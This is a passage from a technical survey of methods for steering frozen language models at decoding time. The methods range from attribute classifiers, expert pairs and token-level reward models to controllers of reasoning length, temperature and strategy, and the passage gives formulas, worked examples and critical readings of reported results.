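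$$P(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid a)}{P(a)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid a) + P(\bar a)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar a)}$$

In practice, GeDi also adjusts for the length of the text. It then raises the result to a power above 1, multiplies it by the large model's probabilities and removes some of the lowest-scoring tokens.

The contrast helps when the training texts differ from the text that the user wants. For example, a small model trained on film reviews might have to continue the text "The". With the positive code, it gives "film" a probability of 0.40 and "wonderful" 0.08. With the negative code, "film" stays at 0.40 and "wonderful" falls to 0.02. If both classes start out equally likely, the chance of the positive class is 0.5 after "film" and 0.8 after "wonderful". GeDi therefore favours "wonderful" but not "film", even though the small model gives "film" a higher probability under both codes.

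Krause and colleagues tested this by having the models continue passages from the start of book chapters. When the small model wrote the text under the positive code, raters thought that 61% of its continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it steered GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2. Positive steering raised average positivity from 3.18 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and negative steering lowered it to 1.98.

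Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models: an expert fine-tuned on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the opposite one. The new logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti}})$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's by $(p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{anti}})^{\alpha}$. If both models have learned from the same kind of text, Bayes' rule shows what the ratio estimates:

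$$\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x \mid s)}{p_{\text{anti}}(x \mid s)} = \frac{P(a \mid s,x)\,/\,P(\bar a \mid s,x)}{P(a \mid s)\,/\,P(\bar a \mid s)}$$

The ratio is the factor by which a token changes the odds of the attribute. In the essay example, the odds of a polite comment are 0.25 after "bad", 9 after "promising" and 1.5 after "long". At α = 1, DExperts multiplies these odds by the ordinary probabilities and rescales the results to get 0.04, 0.86 and 0.10. Bayes' rule raises "promising" only to 0.55 because it multiplies by the chance of a polite comment, which can't exceed 1, instead of the odds, which have no upper limit.

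Liu and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 Large. They generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt and counted the prompts for which an automatic detector classified at least one continuation as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. If that model gives every token a probability of one in 30, the perplexity is 30. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but repetitive text can also score low.

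| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on harmless web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Human raters saw a much smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the experts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

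Changing sentiment was harder when the prompt favoured the opposite sentiment. DExperts made 94.5% of continuations positive after neutral prompts, but only 36.4% after prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. With only an anti-expert to steer away from negative text, the figure was 4.4%, which suggests that steering a model away from one property doesn't necessarily steer it towards the opposite.

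### From attributes to rewards

A comment can be more or less helpful, so a simple yes or no isn't enough for every property. A reward gives each finished text a number, and the aim is to raise the average reward while staying close to the base model. For one token, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \sum_x \pi(x)\,V(x) \;-\; \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the base model's probability and $\pi$ is the steered model's. $V(x)$ is the average reward of the texts the base model would write after $x$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $p$ and grows as they differ more. Without this penalty, the steered model would drift into text that scores well but reads badly.

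To find the maximum, define a new distribution $q(x) = p(x)e^{\alpha V(x)}/C$, where $C$ is the sum of $p(x)e^{\alpha V(x)}$ over all tokens. Combining the two sums gives

$$J(\pi) = \log C - \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

The remaining sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $q$. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The best choice is therefore

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\alpha V(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{\alpha V(y)}}$$

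If $V$ is the logarithm of the attribute's probability and α is 1, this is Bayes' rule again. In the essay example, a reward of 1 for a polite comment and 0 for any other gives $V$ the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6.

| α | bad | promising | long | Average reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

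Going from α = 2 to α = 5 adds less reward than going from 0 to 2, but nearly quadruples the divergence.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved this result in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* and trained prefix scorers, which estimate $V$ for unfinished text. They compared two training methods. In the first, as in FUDGE, the base model writes a text and the scorer learns to predict the text's final reward from every earlier point. In the second, CD-Q, the scorer learns to match the probability-weighted average of its own estimates for the possible next tokens, and uses the true reward only at the end of the text. For "Your essay is", the first method's target is 0 or 1, depending on how one sampled comment turned out, while CD-Q's target is 0.49 once its later estimates are correct. This steadier target may explain why CD-Q's predictions of length were much less noisy.

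The scorers were tested on a small PaLM 2 model in two ways. The first method adjusted the probability of each token. The second sampled several blocks of up to 32 tokens, kept the highest-scoring block and continued from there. When the goal was longer chat replies, choosing among six blocks at a time worked about as well as writing 50 full replies and keeping the longest.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. Adjusting single tokens helped little, but choosing among blocks helped substantially. Larger blocks generally worked better, and choosing among complete replies worked best. This is consistent with unfinished text being hard to judge. But even on finished text, the scorers were weaker than the reward model they had learned from, agreeing with human preferences on 63% of pairs compared with its 71%.

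Rewards can have side effects too. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made the replies longer. Mudgal and colleagues kept the length steady by adding a second reward for shorter text, but lost part of the improvement.

### Rewards for single tokens

Most reward models score a complete response. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead trained a small language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for individual tokens. The reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is their sum:

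$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The training data are pairs of responses in which people preferred one, $y^w$, to the other, $y^l$. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[\,r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $\beta_r$ is a constant. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of −20, the other has −24, and $\beta_r$ is 0.5. The loss is then 0.13. If the rewards were the other way round, it would be 2.13, and training would shift probability towards the tokens of the preferred response. People label only whole responses, but the model learns which tokens make the difference. In an example about handling disagreement, it gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

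GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability, $\pi_r$, raised to the power α, so each token takes one pass through each model. Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can represent any preference between complete responses. However, GenARM adjusts each token separately, as a lower temperature does, so it only approximates the best distribution over complete responses. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM matched direct preference optimisation, a common way of fine-tuning on preferences, and that a reward model with 7 billion parameters could steer a frozen model with 70 billion.

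Several rewards can act at once, each with its own weight $w_i$:

$$p(y_t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y_t)\prod_i \pi_i(y_t)^{\alpha w_i}$$

A user could set helpfulness to 0.7 and harmlessness to 0.3, then change the balance without retraining. But each added preference requires running another model at every token, and separately trained models may conflict. *PARM* (2025) addresses this by training one reward model with some parameters shared between preferences and others specific to each, which it combines according to the requested weights.

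The newest design, by Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, has no separate parameters for each preference. It computes shared features $h$ from the text and adjusts them according to the requested mixture:

$$\tilde h = (1+\gamma)\odot h + \eta$$

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, and the module computes the scaling γ and the shift η from the mixture. For example, if a feature is 2.0, γ is 0.5 and η is −0.2, the new value is 2.8. Xie and colleagues argue that this avoids confusion between features learned separately for different preferences.

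UniARM reportedly improved two measures of the balance between helpfulness and safety. Hypervolume, which measures how wide and how good the range of achievable compromises is, rose by 18.5%. The mean inner product, which measures how well the rewards match the requested weights, rose by 30.2%. When a smaller UniARM steered a larger frozen model, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%. UniARM was trained on preference labels from existing reward models, not people, so it inherits those models' mistakes.

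### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning uses the DExperts formula to give a large model the effect of fine-tuning without changing its weights. Someone fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to the large model's:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

Suppose a large untuned model is given "Why is the sky blue?" and has a probability of 0.2 of starting an answer and 0.8 of writing another exam question. The small model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 before tuning, and 0.9 and 0.1 after it. At α = 1, the large model's probabilities are multiplied by the same ratios, which gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the answer and 0.8 / 9 = 0.09 for the question. After normalization, the probability of an answer is 95%. If tuning didn't change the small model's relative probabilities for two later words, such as "scattering" and "reflection",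 the two small models cancel out and the choice between the words depends on the large model's probabilities, which reflect its better knowledge.

The reward derivation explains why this can work. If tuning has brought the small model to the optimum $\pi^*$, the log ratio of its tuned to untuned probabilities is $\alpha V(x)$ minus a constant. The difference in logits is thus the reward the small model has learned, and adding it to the large model's logits steers the large model by the same reward. This method is limited because $V$ describes how the small model would continue, which may differ from what the large one would write. If tuning has trained the small model to guess when it lacks knowledge, that behavior may also carry over.

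Liu and colleagues' toxicity results show that a pair of small models can steer a larger one. Their smallest experts reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity as much as the large experts did, with some loss of fluency. But avoiding insults is a simpler change than learning to follow instructions.

### Modules that work through prompts

In some designs, a classifier adjusts only the prompt. These prompts consist of vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent tokens, but the vectors needn't correspond to words.

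Wang and Sha (2024), in *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*, objected that PPLM disrupts the model by changing its memory of the whole text at every token. Their method, Prompt-PPC, places ten vectors before the text and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust only those, five times per token. GPT-2 was not trained to follow a changing prompt, so they also fine-tuned a small part of it with reinforcement learning. The reward was the classifier's score minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

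| Version | Topic score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 23.6 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 51.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.78 | 44.3 |
| Changing prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.66 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning, no changing prompt | 0.77 | 32.4 |
| Prompt-PPC (both) | 0.83 | 29.4 |
| Prompt-PPC without the penalty | 0.88 | 54.1 |

The complete method beat PPLM and FUDGE on both measures. But fine-tuning alone accounted for 0.40 of its 0.46 gain over GPT-2, and a fine-tuned model is no longer frozen. The topic score is based on how many related words appear, so adding more of them can raise it. The topic score was highest without the penalty, but the text was less fluent and less varied.

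*Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains 30 prompt vectors in advance and keeps GPT-2 Large frozen. During training, the model continues 480 short openings with the vectors placed in front of them, and a smaller GPT-2 classifies the results. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a single token, so the method replaces that choice with a softmax at a very low temperature, which puts nearly all the weight on one token but lets the classifier's error flow back to the vectors. A second loss term keeps the token probabilities close to those without the prompt. After training, the model generates text using the 30 vectors, without the classifier or any gradients.

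Ajwani and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 92.7% for controlling sentiment, with prompts and a classifier based on film reviews. That figure comes from keeping the best of three texts. With a single text, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 70.3% for GeDi and 58.3% for PPLM. They say they chose the best text by fluency and variety, which makes the large jump in sentiment accuracy hard to explain. With single texts, their method also trailed GeDi on restaurant reviews and toxicity but beat it on formality. Its text was far more fluent on all four tests, with a perplexity of 25 against GeDi's 127 on the film-review test. When they left out the term that protects fluency, accuracy on that test fell to 35.4%, because training produced vectors that fooled the classifier.

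### High strength and lost meaning

Very strong steering makes every text express the property in the same way, which is called attribute collapse. In the essay example, DExperts gives "promising" a probability of 99.8% at α = 3.2, the strength that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, so nearly every student would get the same compliment.

Rare words can also become too probable, as in prompt contrast. If the example also includes "flawless", with an ordinary probability of one in 10,000 and a 99.5% chance of leading to a polite comment, its odds are 199, so its probability under DExperts rises from 0.6% at α = 1 to 87% at α = 3.2. If the program multiplied by the chance instead of the odds, "flawless" would stay below 0.1% at either strength. Liu and colleagues prevent this problem by first applying top-p sampling to the base model's probabilities, which cuts off unlikely words. This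 cutoff doesn't prevent the repetition of "promising".

Strong steering may also change what a text means. Liu and colleagues tried using DExperts to rewrite sentences in a different tone. "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" became a sentence about cats playing "with rotten cereal". A review that praised the food but complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". The experts received only the new text as input, so their predictions couldn't account for differences from the original.

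Yang and Klein compared how two methods affect style and meaning in translations from informal Spanish into formal English. FUDGE raised an automatic formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and slightly raised the translations' overlap with reference versions, from 17.0 to 18.0. Passing the finished translations through a model trained to make text formal raised the formality score to 0.96 but cut the overlap to 7.9.

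The strength of control can also change as a text grows. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (Pascual, Egressy and colleagues, 2021) needs no trained module and instead adds a bonus to words whose meaning is close to a required keyword. The bonus increases exponentially as the remaining space shrinks. If the keyword still hasn't appeared near the end, the bonus becomes infinite, which forces the keyword into the text. FUDGE can't guarantee its result in this way because its classifier only estimates the attribute.

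### Classifiers on unfamiliar text

A module inherits the limits of its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups or is written by members of racial minorities. A module trained on such judgements could make a model avoid harmless mentions of those groups.

The benefit may also depend on the prompt. Dathathri and colleagues found that PPLM reduced toxicity from 63.6% to 4.6% on strings designed to provoke racist text. On three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

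Switching to another base model seems to cause fewer problems. Mudgal and colleagues applied their scorers to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and the scorers still did about as well as choosing among complete replies. However, a module that works on logits needs the same vocabulary as the base model, because the program combines their outputs token by token.

### Extra computation

The designs differ widely in speed. On Krause and colleagues' hardware, GPT2-XL on its own took 0.060 seconds per token, compared with 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. A 256-token text would therefore take about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes, respectively.

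When a module is itself a language model, the computation it adds depends mainly on its size. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters adds about 10% to the computation of a base model with 70 billion. Proxy tuning with two 7-billion-parameter models adds about 20%. DExperts triples the computation if its experts are as large as the base model. Generating six blocks and choosing one takes about six times as much computation as generating one text, plus the scoring, but the blocks can be generated in parallel.

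## Modules that control how and how long a model reasons

Control modules can also act on a model's chain of thought. They can set how randomly the model picks each token (with a temperature), how long it reasons before answering (with a token limit), and what strategy it follows next, such as checking a result or rereading the problem. The strategy is harder to set than the other two because no single number represents it.

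### Budget forcing

The simplest way to control length needs no trained module. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then writes its answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing, which controls when that marker appears. A program can insert the marker to stop the reasoning early, so the model has to answer with what it has so far. It can also prolong the reasoning by blocking the marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) mentions that a program stopping the reasoning early can optionally add "Final Answer:" after the marker so that the model gives its current best answer.

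Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Forcing the fine-tuned model to keep reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems.

A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), finds that adding "Wait" can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the model repeats its earlier answer, and on some it switches back and forth between answers. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the effect of cutting reasoning short. This lowers accuracy at short lengths, so accuracy appears to rise with length even if adding "Wait" never helps.

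A fixed rule also treats all problems alike. One version in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) keeps adding "Wait" until the chain of thought reaches an exact number of tokens, whether the question is a simple sum or a competition problem. *AlphaOne* (2025) argues that a method should set both the total length and the points at which the model slows down to reconsider. Learned controllers base each decision on the reasoning so far.

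### A second model that supervises the first

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to control the reasoning of a larger frozen model. The larger model pauses whenever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark. The controller receives the problem and the latest reasoning, and chooses one of four actions.

| Action | What the program inserts into the reasoning |
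|---|---|
| Continue | nothing |
| Fast | a request for only the essential derivation, without repetition |
| Skip | a request for the minimum reasoning needed to reach the answer |
| Stop | a statement that the reasoning is sufficient, and a request to conclude |

The requests are the same for every problem and contain no hints about the solution, so the frozen model still has to find the answer.

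Wen and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\dfrac{L_{\max}-L_i}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens the frozen model generated, and $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. Suppose three attempts are correct, with 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and a fourth, with 1,000 tokens, is wrong. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, which average 0.69. Training makes the controller's choices in the first three attempts more likely, especially those in the shortest, and its choices in the fourth less likely. Because only correct attempts are rewarded for being short, the controller can't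 raise its reward by cutting every solution off early.

Training mostly taught the controller not to intervene in the reasoning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained controller chose "fast" at 87% of the pauses and "continue" at fewer than 1%. After training, it chose "continue" at 77%. Larger general-purpose models were poor controllers without training. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 76.4% of MATH-500, compared with 85.2% without a controller and 88.0% with the trained controller.

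The next table gives averages over four tests of mathematics and science. The controller trained only with the first of the four models.

| Frozen model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

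The controller shortened output for every model on every test, by 29% to 63%, even with its own tokens counted. When both models shared a single graphics processor, Qwen3-8B's average time per question on the science test also fell, from 81 seconds to 22.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. On AIME 2024, the 7B model rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, while the 32B model solved one fewer. Wen and colleagues also tried eight other versions of the controller, with different rewards, actions, timing or size. None scored above 44.0% on AIME, below the 7B model's 50.0% without a controller. One differed from the final version only in giving a correct answer a reward of 1.5 instead of 1. It equalled or beat the final version on all four other tests but scored 40.7% on AIME. The final version's AIME result may therefore be partly due to chance.

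Simpler methods save tokens, but with less success. Prompting the 7B model not to think shortened its text by 65% but lowered its average accuracy to 47.2%. DEER periodically asks the model for a trial answer and ends the reasoning once the model is confident enough in that answer. It shortened Qwen3-8B's text by 32%, with an accuracy of 68.0%.

### A temperature for every token

Random sampling can help at one point in a solution and hurt at another. Suppose a solution starts with a choice of approach, and the model gives the wrong approach a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. Twenty digits follow, and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding gets every digit right but always takes the wrong approach, so it never solves the problem. Sampling at a temperature of 1 takes the right approach 45% of the time but gets all twenty digits right only 12% of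 the time, so it succeeds in about 5% of attempts. Sampling the approach and then decoding the digits greedily succeeds in 45% of attempts.

Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, trained small modules, called decoding adapters, to make such choices. At each token, the adapter receives the frozen model's activations and the number of tokens left, and picks one of four temperatures. After each complete answer, a method called REINFORCE updates the adapter's weights $\theta$:

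$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-\bar r)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, b_t)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and η is the step size. The last term is the probability of choosing temperature $a_t$, given the activations $h_t$ and the remaining budget $b_t$. The update makes all the temperature choices behind a correct answer more likely and those behind a wrong answer less likely. The method cannot identify which choices mattered, and training was unstable at first. Su and colleagues stabilised it by ignoring tokens with a probability above 0.95, where temperature makes little difference, and by removing problems whose rewards were too rare or too noisy to learn from.

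On the MATH test, the adapter raised accuracy from 72.1% with greedy decoding to 82.3%. Without information about the remaining budget, it reached 78.0%. A version that received only the entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, got 72.0%. So the activations must contain useful information beyond the model's uncertainty, though Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explains the adapter's choices. They also trained an adapter to choose a single setting for each problem, but it gained only about two points.

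The per-token gain is surprisingly large. With the per-problem adapter, at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.8% of problems. The per-token adapter solved a larger share with one attempt, just by changing the temperature. This is possible, since eight samples with a fixed setting can all fail in the way the twenty digits did, but such a large effect needs independent replication.

### Temperature and length together

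*AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind GCoT-decoding) presents a module that controls both temperature and reasoning length. At breaks in the text (the ends of sentences and lines, and numbered steps), a small network picks one of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and one of five limits on the total number of reasoning tokens, from 0 to 4,096. Its inputs are statistics about the next-token probabilities, the share of the token budget already used, the kind of break and the current settings. It doesn't use the frozen model's activations.

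In one example, Qwen3-8B converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The module starts with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Once the model has recalled the formula and substituted the numbers, the module lowers the temperature to 0.3 and the limit to 256. When both coordinates are known, the module sets the limit to 0, which ends the reasoning, and the model writes the answer at a temperature of 0.

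Training used only finished texts. Qwen3-4B attempted 981 problems with each of the 20 combinations of settings, and each text received the score

$$r = c - 0.2\,\tilde{C}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde{C}$ is the text's length in standard deviations above the average for that problem. A correct text one standard deviation shorter than average scores 1.2, a correct one that much longer scores 0.8, and a wrong one that much shorter scores 0.2. The network then learned to prefer the settings that had led to high scores at comparable points.

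Luo and colleagues compared the module with the temperature that the models' developers recommend, 0.6, on six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Frozen model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 73.2% | 1,941 → 982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% → 77.8% | 1,949 → 880 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.0% → 65.1% | 1,443 → 1,208 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.1% → 81.7% | 2,205 → 998 |

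The gains are modest but consistent. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and each of three separately trained copies of the module raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on every test.

The two controls also worked better together. On three of the tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 75.9% at the recommended temperature. Controlling only the temperature raised this to 76.6%, while controlling only the length lowered it to 75.2% but removed two thirds of the tokens. Controlling both gave 78.1% with 62% fewer tokens. Even the best fixed combination for each test, which a user couldn't know in advance, averaged only 76.9%.

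The module fails when the model is confident but wrong. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-8B made an early mistake and continued fluently. Its next-token probabilities were concentrated, so the module cut the budget and left too little for the model to check its work. Chain-of-thought decoding has the same weakness because it relies on answer confidence.

In these tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 63.0% at the recommended temperature but only 56.4% with greedy decoding. Wen and colleagues used greedy decoding for the frozen models in all their MetaCtrl experiments. If this also lowered their models' accuracy, part of MetaCtrl's gain may come from reducing that loss, and a user who already samples at the recommended temperature would gain less.

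### Whether sampling and stopping are everything

Luo and colleagues also claim that sampling and stopping are the only two things anyone can control while a frozen model generates a single text. They reason that at each step, the text either ends or continues with a token drawn from some probability distribution, so an intervention can affect the text only by changing the chance of ending, that distribution, or both.

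They exclude two possible counterexamples from the claim: beam search, because it maintains several texts at once, and any method that deletes and rewrites tokens. Changing the activations counts as sampling control because the change can affect the text only through the next-token probabilities. They do not discuss inserted text, which both budget forcing and MetaCtrl depend on.

Inserted text fits their definition of sampling control, which includes any transformation of the next-token probabilities, because inserting "Wait" has the same result as giving "Wait" a probability of 1. But by that definition, a controller that forces an entire correct solution, token by token, is also only controlling the sampling. The claim is then true of every possible method, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

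A narrower definition would cover only the usual sampling settings, such as temperature, top-p and repetition penalties, which would make inserted text a third kind of control. MetaCtrl's "fast" request is about 14 tokens long. If the model gave each token a probability of 10%, it would write the request on its own once in 100 trillion attempts, and no practical temperature would make it likely. An inserted sentence also stays in the text, where the model processes it as an instruction at every later step, whereas temperature affects later tokens only through the tokens it helped to select.

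One could also rule out inserted text, since the claim excludes information from outside the text being written, and Wen and colleagues wrote MetaCtrl's requests. But then the claim holds only because it leaves out a method that works. Either way, it doesn't show that a controller that sets only a temperature and a token limit can do everything worth doing, because such a controller can give a model more room to check its answer but can't insert text requesting a check.

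### One edit to the stored activations

Controllers can also influence reasoning without adding any words. At every layer, a model's key-value cache stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to determine how much weight to give the earlier token, and the value is the information they take from it. PPLM changed this cache before every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, change it only once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it writes anything.

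To find the right change, they build pairs of prompts with worked examples. In one prompt of each pair, the examples include reasoning steps, mostly written by GPT-4o, and in the other they contain only the answers. The average difference between the keys at the prompt's last token gives a steering vector $S^k$, and the average difference between the values gives $S^v$. When a new question comes in, the program adds both to the cache at every layer:

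$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

The two steering strengths were typically about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. If one number in the value list is 0.2 and its average difference is 0.05, the new number is 0.2 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.5. Because the model looks these entries up without recomputing them, the edit doesn't build up from layer to layer as repeated changes to the activations can. Each token took about 10 milliseconds with or without the edit, compared with 15 for ordinary activation steering.

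The edit makes models write more. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 156 tokens to 297 on average, compared with 175 when it was asked to think step by step. Accuracy changed much less. Belitsky and colleagues tested six small tuned models on four sets of questions, and the edit was more accurate than the "step by step" prompt in 13 of the 24 comparisons and less accurate in 11. It was more accurate for all six models on a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, where written steps should matter most, it raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the prompt, so much of the added text didn't help the models calculate.

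Results were better on a larger model. The edit raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on part of the MATH test from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the edit and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9%, and using both raised it to 48.0%. Belitsky and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each model and test, so a new kind of question would require tuning them again.

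They also used the method to choose a style of reasoning. They wrote solutions to 20 questions in five styles, made a steering vector for each style, and applied the vectors to a model with only 360 million parameters. The model followed the requested structure in 95% of answers for numbered steps, 95% for chains of cause and effect and 90% for analogies, but in only 35% for a strategy followed by its execution and 15% for labelled deductions. It could still reason badly when it followed the structure. Asked what happens when a meteorite makes a planet rotate faster, it began its analogical answer by comparing the planet with Earth, as requested, but then claimed that faster-rotating planets tend to have more massive cores.

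### Steering towards a strategy

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to control which of five strategies a reasoning model uses next: restating the problem, planning, backtracking from a mistake, verifying a result by another method, or exploring a hypothesis.

An ordinary steering vector for backtracking would mix several strategies, because passages with backtracking often contain others too. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that can help separate these strategies. It learns to rebuild the model's activations, here lists of 4,096 numbers, by adding up at most 50 directions from a collection of 65,536. This limit encourages each direction to represent a single concept.

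Fang and colleagues then looked for the few directions that produce a given strategy. They calculated how much each direction would raise the logit of every token, and kept those that strongly raised the logits of words typical of a strategy, such as "another" for verification. This left 143 directions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B. They tested these on 50 partly written solutions and kept the one that worked best for each strategy. They then added it to the activations as a steering vector at each of the next 512 tokens.

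For each solution, three language models voted on whether the steered continuation showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered one. The table gives the success rate, averaged over both models and all five strategies.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the logits of the typical words | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
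| Ordinary steering vector | 62% | 72% |
| Direction from the sparse autoencoder | 76% | 87% |

On the mathematics problems, inserted instructions got Qwen3-8B to plan in 81% of cases but to backtrack in only 12%, compared with 92% and 78% for the autoencoder's directions. Controllers like MetaCtrl act only through inserted text, so a model may follow their instructions to be brief but not their instructions to look for its own mistakes.

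Raising the logits of typical words often changed the wording without changing the strategy. In one solution, the model had been testing values of $m$ one by one. With a higher logit for "another", it wrote that it would check "m=another value" and continued as before. With the autoencoder's direction, it looked for a different approach. The two methods may still be related, because in the main experiments the direction acts on the model's last layer, whose output is used to compute the logits. The edit therefore raises and lowers logits across the entire vocabulary in a roughly fixed pattern, instead of raising them for a few listed words.

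Fang and colleagues also tested whether changing strategy can correct a failed solution. They collected wrong answers, added "wait" to restart the reasoning, and steered the model towards a strategy chosen by a separately trained module. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each method corrected.

| Model | Test | Budget forcing | Autoencoder steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 21% | 33% |
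| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Graduate-level science | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Graduate-level science | 5% | 12% |

The reported average improvement of 7 points in accuracy applies only to answers that were already wrong. If a model gets 80% of questions right, correcting 7% of the remaining 20% would raise its overall accuracy by 1.4 points. In practice, a user doesn't know which answers are wrong and would have to restart the correct ones too, and some of those might become wrong.

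### What the controllers aim for

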